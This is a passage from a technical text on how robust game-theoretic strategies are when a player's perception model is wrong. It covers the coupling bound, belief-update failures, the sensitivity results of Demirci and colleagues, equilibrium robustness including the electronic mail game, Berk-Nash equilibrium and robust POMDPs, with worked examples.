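With β = 0.9 and R = 1, total payoffs span a range of 10, and a mismatch of ε = 0.02 can reduce the total payoff by at most 2. At ε = 0.1 the bound equals the whole range, so it gives no information. Without the simplification to Rtε, the sum is Rε/((1 − β)(1 − β + βε)), which lowers the bounds from 2 to 1.7 and from 10 to 5.3. As in the one-move game, the regret from mismatch is at most twice the loss.

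In some games, the loss equals the sharper bound exactly. Suppose the guard from the two-door game works every night, earning 1 for each attacker caught, until the first break-in ends the game. In the model the signal is always correct, so with a discount factor of 0.9, following it guarantees a total of 10. If the signal is actually wrong 2% of the time at both doors, the guarantee is 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.98² + … = 8.3, a loss of 1.7. If a break-in lost the guard only that night's payoff and the game went on, the loss would be 0.2. The bound must hold for games in which a single mistake is final, so it is very pessimistic for games in which the player can recover.

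### A player with wrong beliefs

A player who updates its beliefs with the wrong model can become confident of something false after a misleading percept. The coupling bound already includes the resulting harm. Yan and colleagues define a strategy as a rule that assigns action probabilities to each history of a player's own observations and actions. The player computes its belief only as a step in applying this rule, so the same history leads to the same belief and action probabilities, whichever game produced it.

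A program that updates its belief with the modelled rates and then looks up an action is therefore one fixed strategy, and it is minimax in the modelled game. By the same reasoning, the online strategy for neuro-symbolic games guarantees at least the modelled value in the real game, minus both the solver's tolerance and the coupling loss. However, the program must produce an action after every history, including those that cannot occur in the modelled game.

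### Percepts near the network's borders

If the perception model assigns exactly one percept to each state, the total variation distance in a state is the probability that the real percept is a different one. So ε is the highest error rate in any state, however rare that state is in the data.

The worst states usually lie at the borders between labels. For example, a network might take as input a position estimated from camera images, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 5 cm. The error puts the estimate on the wrong side of a border about 0.1% of the time at 15 cm from the border, 2% at 10 cm, 16% at 5 cm and 50% at the border itself. So ε is 0.5, and the bound for 20 percepts is almost 100%.

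A designer who knows the error rate in each state can get a tighter bound than one based on the worst rate alone. The probability that the two play-outs ever differ is at most the expected sum of the error rates in the states that the modelled game visits. If the error rate is 10% near a border and 0.1% elsewhere, and the laws of motion let the opponent keep the state near a border for only two of 20 steps, the probability of a difference is at most about 20%. The worst-state bound is 88%. The designer can find the opponent strategy that makes a wrong percept most likely by fixing player 1's strategy and optimizing over the opponent's.

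### Percepts with zero probability in the model

When a percept fits no state in the player's belief, the update fails because it divides zero by zero. This can happen quickly with a deterministic perception model. For example, an evader hides on the left or right and stays there while the pursuer receives 20 percepts and then searches one side. Under the model, the network is never wrong, but in reality it errs 2% of the time. The first percept makes the pursuer certain of one side, so the first percept that contradicts it has zero probability and the update fails. About a third of games include such a contradiction.

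The way a program stores beliefs can cause the same failure even when the model is right. Yan and colleagues represent a belief by a finite set of weighted points, called particles. If no particle lies in the region that produces the percept, all the weights become zero. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that particle-based beliefs are more vulnerable to disturbances than region-based ones, and that a good approximation can require many particles.

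Programmers usually repair the update in one of these ways:

- They give every percept a small probability in every state. One contradictory percept then weakens the belief without destroying it. The designer should solve the game again with the altered model, because otherwise the strategy and the beliefs come from different models.
- They ignore the percept and keep the predicted belief. This works for an isolated glitch, but if the belief is already wrong, the program discards the correct percepts that could have put it right.
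- They restart from a broad belief over all states that fit the latest percept. The player recovers from its error but loses what it had learned, and an opponent who can provoke such percepts can make it lose this information repeatedly.
- They switch to a cautious action such as braking. Some safety shields also keep a whole set of possible beliefs during play.

In the hiding game, a pursuer who ignores contradictory percepts relies on the first one and finds the evader 98% of the time. A pursuer who restarts after a contradiction relies on the last percept and does equally well. A pursuer who allows for a 2% error rate can combine all 20 percepts, which raises the success rate to almost 100%.

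The coupling bound allows the success rate to fall to 67% with any of these repairs. Ignoring the percept, restarting and braking change what the player does only after histories that have zero probability in the modelled game, so the guarantee for the modelled game still holds and the bound applies unchanged.

### How a wrong model changes the beliefs

The coupling bound is too pessimistic for many systems because the effect of old errors fades over time. Research on how much this helps has concentrated on problems with one player, who minimises a cost. In *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control*, Kara and Yüksel (2018) examine whether a strategy computed for wrong transition probabilities approaches the optimum as those probabilities approach the true ones. They separately studied wrong initial beliefs, which enter only once, whereas wrong transition probabilities affect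 every step.

Kara and Yüksel proved convergence under mild assumptions when the transition probabilities converge in total variation. Under weak or setwise convergence, the result requires further restrictions on the dynamics and the sensor. The distinction matters for robots with nearly deterministic motion. If a robot moves exactly 1 metre and the model predicts exactly 1.001 metres, the total variation distance between the true and predicted distributions is 1, its maximum, and it remains 1 for any nonzero error, however small.

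These theorems prove convergence, but most don't give a rate. Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025) gave explicit bounds in *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* and extended them in a 2026 revision. They treat the belief as the state of the problem. Given a current belief and an action, the next belief is random because the percept is random. They then ask how far the distribution of next beliefs under the wrong model is from the true distribution.

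They measure this with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. Two players who are certain of positions 1 cm apart hold beliefs at a Wasserstein distance of 1 cm, even though the total variation distance is 1. Let D be the largest distance between any two states and let τ be the mismatch in the transition probabilities, measured like ε. (The paper's total variation distance runs from 0 to 2, so its constants look different.) For a compact state space, which in ordinary space means a closed and bounded one, Demirci and colleagues proved that

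distance between the distributions of next beliefs ≤ 3D(τ + ε).

For percept errors, one D comes from the change in how often each percept occurs, and the other two from the change in the belief that follows each percept. The result holds without any smoothness assumption on the dynamics or the sensor.

The bound has the right form. If a sensor that distinguishes two states errs 12% of the time and the model assumes 10%, ε is 0.02. A player that starts from even odds ends up 90% sure when it should be 88% sure, so its belief is off by 0.02. With D = 1, the bound allows 0.06. In another two-state example from the paper, the ratio of the distance to 2Dε approaches 1 as ε shrinks, so the constant multiplying Dε in a general bound cannot be below 2.

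### Which distances are too weak

Demirci and colleagues also showed that the percept mismatch has to be measured in total variation. In a variant of the earlier strip examples, the real readings are pure noise between 0 and 1. In the model, narrow strips of that range alternate between the two states, so each reading reveals the state exactly. Shifting readings by about a strip's width turns one sensor into the other, so the Wasserstein distance between them goes to zero as the strips narrow. Yet the player becomes certain of the state at every reading, even though the correct belief never changes. As with the earlier examples, the problem does not arise for a fixed finite list of percepts.

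For transition errors, the Wasserstein distance is sufficient if the percept probabilities change gradually with the state. A second counterexample shows why this condition is necessary. The state is a number between 0 and 1, and the sensor outputs "high" from ½ upwards and "low" below that. The true next state is either 0 or exactly ½, with equal probability, so the percept reveals it. In the model, the next state is either 0 or slightly less than ½, with equal probability, and the percept is always "low". The distance between the two distributions of next beliefs is ¼, however small this error in position is.

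The sensor in this example behaves like a network that outputs only its top label. The player's perception model is correct, but half the time the player receives the percept "high", which has zero probability under its model of the dynamics. So a tiny error in the dynamics model alone can make the belief update fail.

### Correct beliefs, wrong beliefs and lasting errors

A designer can use a strategy computed for the wrong model in two ways. In policy transfer, the player knows the true model and updates its beliefs correctly, but follows a strategy that is optimal for an approximate model, perhaps because the true one was too hard to solve. Under misspecification, the player knows only the approximate model and also uses it to update its beliefs. This is the usual case when the perception model is estimated from data.

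Whether old errors fade depends on a constant K. If two beliefs are a distance d apart, one step with the same action leads to distributions of next beliefs at most Kd apart. With misspecified percept rates but correct dynamics, Demirci and colleagues show that the expected belief error e satisfies

e at the next step ≤ K × e now + 3Dε.

If K is below 1, the error never exceeds its initial effect plus 3Dε/(1 − K). An error in the initial belief shrinks by the factor K at each step and has no effect on the long-run average cost. If the state never changes and the sensor carries no information, K is 1 and an initial error lasts forever.

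Suppose D is 1, K is 0.5 under both models, and the dynamics and initial belief are correct. Suppose also that the cost of a step lies between 0 and 1 and differs between any two states by at most the distance between them. The theorems limit the extra long-run cost per step to 12ε under policy transfer and 36ε under misspecification, where incorrect beliefs triple the bound. The table compares the misspecification bound for discounted costs with the coupling bound for ε = 0.002. Both limit the extra cost compared with the optimum, as a share of the largest possible total cost.

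| Discount factor β | Coupling | Demirci and colleagues, with K = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| 0.99 | 33% | 7.0% |
| 0.999 | no information | 7.2% |

The coupling bound is better when only about the next ten steps matter much. It fails over long periods because the percepts will almost certainly differ at some point, whereas the other bound accounts for recovery.

Few physical systems meet the conditions for these results. The discounted results require βK < 1, and the long-run results require K < 1. Demirci and colleagues give two ways to establish these bounds, both of which also require the cost to change gradually with the state.

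One way requires the distribution of the next state to change gradually, in total variation, with the current state. In the paper's example, the state is a position between 0 and 1, and the next position follows a normal distribution cut off at the ends of the interval. The paper's formula guarantees a K below 1 for every sensor only if the standard deviation exceeds about 1.2, more than the length of the interval.

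The other way requires dynamics that bring nearby states closer together and a sensor whose percept probabilities change gradually with the state. If each step halves distances and β is 0.9, the percept distributions at opposite ends of the state space must differ by no more than about 0.41 in total variation. A sensor that identifies each end correctly 90% of the time exceeds this limit, because its distributions differ by at least 0.8.

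Neuro-symbolic games generally fail both tests, even without an opponent. The network's percept changes abruptly at each border. From each exact state, the environment moves to one of finitely many exact states, so two nearby starting points usually share no possible next states. The coupling bound still applies to these games.

The paper also shows how to estimate ε when a sensor reading is a function of the state plus normally distributed noise. If the model has the function wrong by at most C and the noise has standard deviation σ, the mismatch is at most about 0.4C/σ. A systematic error of 5 cm gives a bound of 0.04 when σ is 50 cm, but 0.2 when σ is 10 cm, so a more precise sensor requires a more accurate model for the same bound. Labels that a network computes from the reading have at most the same mismatch as the reading.

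Designers sometimes introduce model errors deliberately, dividing the states and readings into cells to make a continuous problem solvable. Demirci and colleagues proved that the resulting loss shrinks in proportion to the size of the cells, under smoothness conditions like those above. Rounding only the readings may lose information, but it causes no mismatch if the player also rounds them when using the strategy.

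### What an opponent adds

The theorems of Demirci and colleagues and of Kara and Yüksel all assume a single player. In a game, the opponent's strategy helps determine how the state changes, so a condition on K would have to hold for every strategy the opponent might use. For example, an evader can prevent old errors from fading by standing still, because the pursuer's uncertainty about where the evader started then remains relevant for the rest of the game.

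The opponent also makes errors harder to recognise. Player 1 updates its beliefs using an assumed strategy for the opponent, so a surprising percept may mean that the network was wrong or that the opponent did something unexpected, and player 1 cannot tell which from the percept alone.

A fully informed opponent can exploit the errors too, because it knows both player 1's belief and the true state. The one-player theorems limit the average belief error, which is enough when chance decides what happens next, but an opponent can wait to attack until the error is large. The coupling bound covers this case because it holds for every opponent strategy, including one that reacts to all past percepts.

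*Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (Sang and Maheshwari, 2026) studies players who remember only a recent window of observations. If the influence of older information fades, an equilibrium of the game with short memories is an approximate equilibrium of the full game, and the approximation improves as the window grows. The paper assumes that the percept probabilities are correct and that the belief computed from the players' shared information does not depend on their strategies. The second assumption generally fails in neuro-symbolic games, where the pursuer's belief depends on how it expects the evader to move.

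### Games without a horizon

A game that models a patrol running for years has no natural discount factor. Theorists analyze such games with the uniform value, the average payoff that player 1 can nearly guarantee with one strategy in every sufficiently long game. The opponent also has one strategy that keeps player 1 from averaging much more than this in every sufficiently long game. Two-player zero-sum stochastic games with finitely many states and actions have a uniform value if both players see the state.

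Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, proved that strategies for these games can be made robust to small errors in how the players weigh present against future payoffs. For any desired accuracy, one strategy is nearly optimal for all sufficiently similar sets of weights, provided that later payoffs never count for more than earlier ones. This strategy may have to depend on past play, even though an optimal strategy for any single known set of weights can depend only on the current state and the time.

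Strategies with this robustness may not exist when the state is hidden. Neyman cites a result by Bruno Ziliotto that games with finitely many states and actions may have no long-run value if the players see each other's actions but not the state. When a game has no such value, no strategies are robust in this sense, even with a correct model. Neyman also states, without giving the proof, that robust optimal strategies do exist in games where chance picks a state once, only one player learns it, and both see all actions.

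Neyman cites a 2003 theorem by Eilon Solan that covers errors in the transition probabilities of finite games with visible states. As the transition probabilities approach those of a given game, the uniform value approaches that game's value, provided that transitions with probability zero in the given game also have probability zero in the approximating games. Without this condition, a small error can change the value greatly. For example, suppose a machine yields a payoff of 1 per step while it runs, and in the model it never breaks down. If the real machine has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking down for good at each step, its long-run average payoff is 0 instead of 1.

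In Solan's theorem, the near-optimal strategies and the time they need to take effect can depend on the exact transition probabilities. At the end of the paper, Neyman poses the open problem of whether a single strategy can be nearly optimal for all transition probabilities close enough to the given ones. A designer who has only estimates of these probabilities would need such a strategy. So even for players who see the state perfectly, theory shows that small errors in the probabilities change the long-run value little, but it does not show that one can choose a near-optimal strategy without knowing the exact probabilities.

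## Proofs and counterexamples when the players are not pure opponents

A real pedestrian usually shares the vehicle's goal of avoiding a crash, and a vehicle that always plans for the worst case may hardly move. When the players' interests partly coincide, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by switching alone. In a zero-sum game, minimax strategies form a Nash equilibrium and all equilibria have the same payoff, but in other games the payoff can vary between equilibria.

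Suppose two robots meet at a narrow door, and each can go or wait. If only one goes, it earns 2 and the other, which gets through later, earns 1. If both go or both wait, they earn nothing. The game has three equilibria: the first robot goes and the second waits, the reverse, or each goes with probability 2/3. A robot's expected payoff is 2, 1 or 2/3, depending on which equilibrium they play, so the game has no single value.

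The proof that the value of a zero-sum game changes continuously relied on the fact that whatever hurts player 2 helps player 1. In the door example, a robot that stops waiting hurts both robots. If a robot still treats the other as an opponent, the earlier bounds apply to its guarantee, because they do not depend on what the other player wants. But the best guarantee here is only 2/3, less than either robot gets when one goes and the other waits.

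A wrong perception model can affect whether an equilibrium like the computed one exists, what payoffs players get in equilibrium, or whether the equilibrium is stable, meaning that players who adjust to each other reach it and stay there.

### An equilibrium payoff that jumps

Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel give a counterexample about payoffs. The state x is drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. Player 1's sensor outputs "low", "middle" or "high", and player 2 observes nothing. For each whole number m, version m of the sensor outputs "middle" when x is between −1/2 − 1/(8m) and 1/2 + 1/(4m). As m grows, these borders approach −1/2 and 1/2, the borders of the limiting sensor.

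Player 1 picks a number u₁ and player 2 picks a number u₂, both between −1 and 1, and each player tries to minimize their own cost. Player 1's cost is (x − u₁)² − u₂². Player 2's cost is u₂² if u₁ is exactly 0, and (u₂ − 1)² otherwise.

Player 1 cannot control u₂, so its best choice is the average position for the label it receives. For the label "middle", this average is 1/(16m) because the range is slightly asymmetric. Player 1 therefore never chooses exactly 0, and player 2 chooses 1 and has a cost of 0. With the limiting sensor, the average is exactly 0, so player 1 chooses 0 half the time. Player 2's best choice is then 1/2, with an expected cost of 1/4. Player 1's cost also jumps by about 3/4, because u₂² falls from 1 to 1/4.

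The total variation distance between the two sensors is 3/(16m). For m = 100, their labels differ in fewer than one case in 500, but the jump is as large as for m = 1.

Player 2's cost is artificial, since few real costs depend on whether a number is exactly 0. But games with a few discrete actions can behave similarly. If player 1 is almost indifferent between two actions, a tiny change in the percept rates can switch its choice, which may greatly change player 2's cost.

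### What an approximate equilibrium still gives

The jump occurs because the players solve the game again for the new sensor. If they keep their old strategies, each player's payoff changes by at most Rε, by the same argument as in a zero-sum game. This leads to a weaker but general result about δ-equilibria, which are approximate equilibria where no player can gain more than δ by changing only their own strategy.

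Suppose the mismatch changes each player's expected payoff by at most δ, whatever strategies the players use. In the modelled game, no player gains by switching from their equilibrium strategy. In the real game, switching may yield up to δ more than in the model and staying up to δ less, so a player can gain at most 2δ by switching. The old equilibrium is therefore a 2δ-equilibrium of the real game. In the counterexample with m = 100, players who keep the strategies for the limiting sensor could each gain less than 0.000004 by switching.

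For a one-move game, δ = Rε. With discounted payoffs over many moves, the coupling bound gives δ = Rε/(1 − β)². For example, if R = 1, β = 0.9 and ε = 0.002, then δ = 0.2, and no player can gain more than 0.4 out of a possible total of 10.

If several players use networks, ε has to measure the mismatch in their joint percepts. Suppose each of two networks errs 5% of the time, and the designer knows this but assumes the errors are independent. If glare from the same low sun causes all the errors, both networks always err together. Each network's percept rates match the model exactly, but the joint mismatch is 0.095.

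### Teams

In a team, all players share one payoff, so they agree on which joint strategy is best. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel proved that the best payoff a team can achieve changes by at most Rε, the same bound as for the value of a zero-sum game. The proof applies the best joint strategy for one information structure to the other. That strategy's payoff changes by at most Rε, and the best strategy for the other structure does at least as well. A team that keeps a strategy computed with the wrong perception model therefore loses at most 2Rε compared with the best it could have done.

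This result concerns the payoff of the best joint strategy and does not ensure that a team finds that strategy. A team can be stuck in a poor equilibrium even with perfect perception. For example, if two robots can move a heavy box only by pushing together, neither gains by starting to push alone.

Better information cannot lower a team's best payoff. In games that are neither team games nor zero-sum, however, it can hurt the player who receives it, because the other players change their strategies knowing that this player is better informed. An improvement to a robot's perception network can therefore lower the robot's equilibrium payoff, even when the improvement is modelled correctly.

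### The electronic mail game

An average gain of 2δ can include a large gain after one rare percept. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) constructs a game in which such a gain prevents coordination. The state is a or b, and each of two players chooses action A or B. The table gives one player's payoffs, with numbers that meet Rubinstein's conditions.

| State and own action | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B |
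|---|---|---|
| State a, action A | 1 | 0 |
| State a, action B | −2 | 0 |
| State b, action A | 0 | 0 |
| State b, action B | −2 | 1 |

Both players want to play A in state a and B in state b, but a player who plays B alone takes a loss. State b has probability 0.4, and only player 1 learns the state. In state b, player 1's computer automatically sends a message to player 2's computer, which confirms it. The first computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent and chooses an action.

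In state b, the computers send 100 messages on average. The players then both know the state, know that the other knows it, and so on through dozens of levels. Yet in any equilibrium in which player 1 plays A in state a, both players always play A. The reasoning goes up one message at a time:

1. If player 2's computer has sent nothing, the state is a (probability 0.6) or the first message got lost (0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004). State a is far more likely, so player 2 plays A.
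2. If player 1's computer has sent one message, either that message or the reply got lost. The probability that the first message got lost is 50.25%, because the reply could get lost only if the first message arrived. Player 2 plays A in that case, so B earns player 1 at most −2 × 0.5025 + 0.4975 = −0.51. A earns 0.
3. If player 2's computer has sent one message, the same calculation applies to that message and the next one from player 1, and so on for every higher count.

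The expected payoff is 0.6, whereas the players could earn 1 if they both knew the state for certain and knew this about each other. The result is the same for any positive loss rate, however small. It concerns both payoffs and existence, because no equilibrium remains in which the players coordinate on the right action in both states.

Suppose instead that both players play B whenever their own computer has sent at least one message. Player 1 then earns 0.988 on average and player 2 earns 0.996. Only player 1 can gain by deviating, and the gain averages 0.004, so this is a very good approximate equilibrium. But when player 1's computer has sent exactly one message, player 1 gains 0.51 by switching to A. Independent players who reconsider after each percept will therefore not follow the rule, although a designer who programs both machines can impose it.

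Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel note that the information in this game does not converge in total variation. As the loss rate falls, the message counts spread over larger and larger numbers.

Later work varied how the messages are sent. *Faulty Communication* showed that coordination still fails with more realistic message timing and with more than two players. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator informs both players symmetrically, and they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. How rarely depends on the payoffs.

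### Which equilibria survive

In *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, Kajii and Morris (1997) asked which equilibria survive every small change of this kind. They start from a game with known payoffs and consider all games in which, with probability at least 1 − ε, each player knows that their own payoffs are the original ones. Otherwise the payoffs may be completely different. An equilibrium is robust if, for small enough ε, every such game has at least one equilibrium with nearly the same behaviour.

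Kajii and Morris's main condition uses p-dominance, which measures how much doubt an equilibrium can withstand. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's action is a best response to any belief that gives probability at least p to all the others playing their equilibrium actions. The value of p may differ between players. Kajii and Morris proved that an equilibrium is robust if these values add up to less than 1.

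In state b of the electronic mail game, a player who expects the other to play B with probability q earns q − 2(1 − q) from B and 0 from A. B is therefore a best response if q is at least 2/3, and A is a best response if the other plays A with probability at least 1/3. The two players' thresholds add up to 4/3 for the equilibrium in which both play B and 2/3 for the one in which both play A, so only the second meets the condition. Apart from ties, every two-player game with two actions each and two pure-strategy equilibria has exactly one robust equilibrium, the one that meets this condition. Here the robust equilibrium has the lower payoff. If the penalty for playing B alone were 0.5 instead of 2, the equilibrium in which both play B would be the robust one.

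The working-paper version, Kajii and Morris (1995), also gives a rate. If both players' numbers are 1/3, a 1% chance that the payoffs differ still leaves an equilibrium in which both play the original actions at least 98% of the time.

Some games have no robust equilibrium at all. In an example with three players, each chooses heads, tails or a safe action worth 1/4. A player who chooses heads or tails earns 1 if one particular neighbour chooses the other side, −1 if that neighbour chooses the same side and 0 if that neighbour plays safe. The only equilibrium is for all three to play safe, and each would earn less by deviating. Now suppose that, in one very rare situation, a player is sure to choose heads. A second player who gives this situation a probability of at least 2/3 chooses tails, a third player who expects tails chooses heads, and the chain continues until nobody ever plays safe.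 Each player then earns about 1/3, which is more than the safe action pays, but the computed equilibrium does not predict their behaviour.

Zero-sum games are safer in this respect too. Kajii and Morris showed that a unique equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game is robust. However, robustness only requires average behaviour to stay close to the equilibrium. In one variant of matching pennies, each player's information completely determines that player's action, yet all four combinations of heads and tails still occur about equally often.

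The electronic mail game needs unlimited message counts, whereas a perception network has a short list of labels. Kajii and Morris proved that if the number of possible situations has a fixed limit, every equilibrium in which each player would strictly lose by switching is robust. But the permitted ε shrinks as the limit grows, and in a game with many moves, players act on histories of percepts. Five labels over 20 moves already give about 95 trillion histories.

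Such equilibria are also robust if the players' signals are independent. The signals of two robots watching the same scene rarely are, because both depend on the scene.

### When beliefs about beliefs have to be close

If an approximate equilibrium requires that no player can gain much by deviating after any percept, closeness in total variation is not enough. The players must also be nearly certain that their beliefs are close, nearly certain that the others are nearly certain, and so on. *Payoff Continuity in Games of Incomplete Information Across Models of Knowledge* (Kambhampati, 2025) describes two definitions of closeness from the 1990s that formalize this condition, one by Monderer and Samet and one by Kajii and Morris. Under either definition, two information structures are close exactly when the payoffs of their approximate equilibria are close in every game with bounded payoffs.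 Kambhampati proved that the two definitions agree under a suitable labeling of the players' possible types of information.

No useful distance of this kind exists for exact equilibria. Gensbittel and colleagues tried to extend their value-based distance to all games with payoffs between −1 and 1 and found the result mostly trivial. An earlier version of their paper, *Value-based distance between the information structures* (2019), shows that most pairs of simple information structures are at the maximum distance of 2. So for almost any change in perception, however small, an equilibrium payoff in some game changes by nearly the whole range, and a designer has to check the particular game.

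In *Incomplete Information Robustness*, Morris and Ui (2025) study an analyst who knows each player's beliefs only approximately and does not know how those beliefs are correlated. They give a sufficient condition for a prediction to hold despite this uncertainty, based on a function that summarises all the players' incentives.

### Players who keep using a wrong model

A player who does not know that its perception model is wrong may keep fitting it to new observations. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe where this can lead. Each player has a set of models that it considers possible, and the truth need not be among them. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium,

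- each player's strategy is optimal given that player's belief, and
- the belief contains only those models in the player's set that best fit the observations the players' actual strategies produce.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how well the model fits. It is the average of log(p/q) over real observations, where p is an observation's true probability and q is its probability under the model. A lower value means a better fit.

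One of their examples has a single player, an instructor who sees a student perform, praises or criticises the student and then sees a second performance. The two performances are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the instructor has no influence. But the instructor believes that the second performance equals the first plus an effect of the praise or criticism. The instructor incurs a penalty for saying something untrue, such as criticising a performance above 0, and the penalty is proportional to the performance's distance from 0.

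Poor performances tend to precede better ones by chance, so criticism seems to help and praise seems to harm. If the loss is twice the distance from 0, the instructor in equilibrium criticises every performance below about 0.88, which is 81% of all performances, although only half are below average. The instructor estimates that criticism adds 0.33 and praise subtracts 1.43. The instructor's own strategy determines which performances receive praise, so these estimates fit the data well, and more data from the same strategy would only confirm them.

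Esponda and Pouzo's main result is that if the players' behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium if the true model is in each player's set of models and the data single out one model.

Existence requires that at least one model in the set give positive probability to everything that can happen. The deterministic perception model of a neuro-symbolic game fails this condition if the real network ever outputs a label other than the one the model predicts. The divergence is then infinite, and fitting cannot make it finite until the designer allows for errors in the model.

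### Learning from misread actions

Players can also misperceive each other's actions. In fictitious play, each player counts how often the other has chosen each action and plays a best response to those frequencies. *Security Games with Decision and Observation Errors* (Nguyen, Alpcan and Başar, 2010) applies a randomized version to an attacker and a defender of a computer network who do not know each other's payoffs. Each player corrects the observed frequencies using estimated error rates.

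For example, suppose the attacker chooses action X 30% of the time. The defender's detector misses X 10% of the time and reports X in 20% of cases where the attacker did something else. The defender then observes X with frequency 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 41%. With the right error rates, the correction gives (0.41 − 0.2)/0.7 = 30%. A defender who assumes 10% for both kinds of error gets (0.41 − 0.1)/0.8 ≈ 39% and prepares for an attacker who chooses X more often than the real one does.

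Nguyen and colleagues proved that when each player has two actions, play still converges under mild conditions, but to a different point if the estimates are wrong. Correct estimates restore the original equilibrium. The result concerns the stability of a continuous-time approximation. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, this does not guarantee that the actual step-by-step process converges.

Uncorrected errors can also prevent convergence. *Filtered Fictitious Play for Perturbed Observation Potential Games and Decentralised POMDPs* (Chapman, Williamson and Jennings, 2012) considers two drones that watch a target. If one drone flies directly above the target and the other takes a secondary position, the first earns 1 and the second earns 0. If both fly above the target, they collide and each loses 4. In each pure-strategy equilibrium, one drone is above the target and the other is not.

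Suppose each drone misreads the other's action with probability ε and makes no correction. Even if the other drone always stays in the secondary position, going above seems to earn (1 − ε) − 4ε = 1 − 5ε. This is negative when ε exceeds 0.2, so neither drone goes above for long. In simulations, the drones reached an equilibrium more than 96% of the time at low error rates, but this rate fell quickly to zero once ε reached 0.2. Drones that corrected for the known error rate were unaffected until ε reached about 0.4.

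In general, uncorrected fictitious play with N players can settle only at equilibria that are p-dominant for p = (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻¹. For five players and a 10% error rate, p is 0.66, so an equilibrium that requires more confidence than this in the others' actions is no longer stable. If players correct their observations imperfectly, the remaining error η replaces ε in the formula.

Chapman and colleagues also tested two simulated robots that push boxes in a world with 100 states. A robot that misreads the other's action also loses track of the state. Uncorrected learning stopped converging at an error rate of about 0.15, and corrected learning at about 0.35. Both thresholds are lower than in the drone game because errors accumulate as each robot plans several moves ahead.

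## Solving the game for every perception model in a set

The bounds so far limit how much a strategy computed for one perception model can lose under another. A designer who doubts the model can instead solve the game for a set of perception models that might be true, usually defined by an interval around each percept rate estimated from data. Nature, the imaginary extra player, picks the model in the set that is worst for player 1. A robust strategy does best against this choice, and its guarantee holds for every model in the set.

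### The robust guard

In the guard game, suppose the signal is 90% correct at the left door, but the designer knows only that its accuracy at the right door, r, is between 60% and 90%. A guard who always goes right after a "right" signal, and goes left with probability x after a "left" signal, catches an attacker with probability 0.9x at the left door and 1 − (1 − r)x at the right. For every x, the chance of a catch at the right door is lowest when r is 60%, so that is the worst case. The robust strategy is therefore the one already found for that model, x = 10/13. The table compares guarantees.

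| Real rate at the right door | Follow the signal | Robust strategy | Best possible if the guard knows the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69.2% | 69.2% |
| 70% | 70% | 69.2% | 75% |
| 80% | 80% | 69.2% | 81.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 69.2% | 90% |

The robust strategy's guarantee stays at 69.2% because the attacker can always go to the left door, where a better signal on the right makes no difference. If the original model was right, the guard could have had a 90% guarantee, so the robust strategy gives up 20.8 percentage points in that case. It gains 9.2 points in the worst case. Following the signal gives the better guarantee whenever the real rate is above 69.2%, but the robust calculation doesn't account for how likely such rates are.

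A guard unwilling to give up this much can instead minimise the largest regret over the set. The guard then goes left after "left" about 93% of the time, which guarantees 62.8% if the real rate is 60% and 83.6% if it is 90%. The guarantee is never more than 6.4 points below the best possible.

The performance given up for robustness also depends on the size of the set. If the designer includes rates as low as 10% at the right door, the robust guarantee falls to 50%, because nature can then make the signal "left" appear nine times in ten at both doors, and the guard learns nothing from it. If the set is too small, the real rates may lie outside it. The basic bound still applies then, so a mismatch of ε from the nearest member lowers the robust guarantee by at most Rε. At a real rate of 55%, the robust guard catches 65.4% of attackers, compared with the 64.2% guaranteed by the bound.

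In this example, one model in the set is the worst for every strategy, but this isn't always the case. Suppose the signal is 90% correct at one door and 60% correct at the other, and only the attacker knows which door is the weak one. The game has a value of 69.2% under either of the two possible models. Yet the guard can guarantee only 60%. If both doors are equally likely to be weak and the attacker always goes to the weak one, the signal is right 60% of the time, and the guard can do no better than that. A robust guarantee can therefore be lower than the value of every game in the set.

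### Fixed and changing errors

Suppose the guard plays every night and learns each morning which door the attacker chose. If the same door stays weak, the guard can work out which one it is, because the signal's accuracy at each door differs between the two models and so every attack provides evidence, whichever door the attacker chooses. After a few dozen nights the guard is almost certain and can secure nearly 69.2% from then on. If nature can pick a new weak door each night, the record of past attacks doesn't help, and the guard can secure only 60%.

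*Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) gives a general definition that makes such assumptions explicit. It concerns robust partially observable Markov decision processes, in which a single player faces nature and no other opponent. Such a process consists of

- finite sets of states and actions, and a reward for each state and action;
- a set U of assignments, each of which fixes all the uncertain numbers in the model and so determines every transition probability;
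- rules for what the player observes in each state, what nature observes and what both observe;
- a stickiness rule, which determines when a choice by nature becomes permanent;
- an order of play, which determines whether nature sees the player's current action before choosing.

The player's strategy π turns past observations and actions into probabilities for the next action. Nature's strategy θ turns nature's own observations, its earlier choices and the player's actions into an assignment from U. Over K steps, the optimal value is

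V* = sup over π of [ inf over θ of E(r₀ + r₁ + … + r_K₋₁) ].

Each state in this definition produces one fixed observation, but Bovy and colleagues show how to include uncertain percept rates by rewriting the model. The percept becomes part of the state, so an uncertain percept becomes an uncertain transition to a combination of true state and percept. The player's strategy may still depend only on the percept. The rates for one true state then appear in the transitions from every state that can lead to it. If a solver lets nature choose separately for each transition, nature can give the same true state different rates. The solver's guarantee remains valid, since this only adds to nature's options, but it may be lower than necessary.

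Bovy and colleagues illustrate stickiness with a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability, whereas wind changes from moment to moment. In an intermediate case, a town may try several positions for the monitors that enforce its no-fly zones, and the probability of detection becomes fixed only once the town settles on one. A camera's sources of error can also be fixed, like a scratched lens, or changing, like passing glare.

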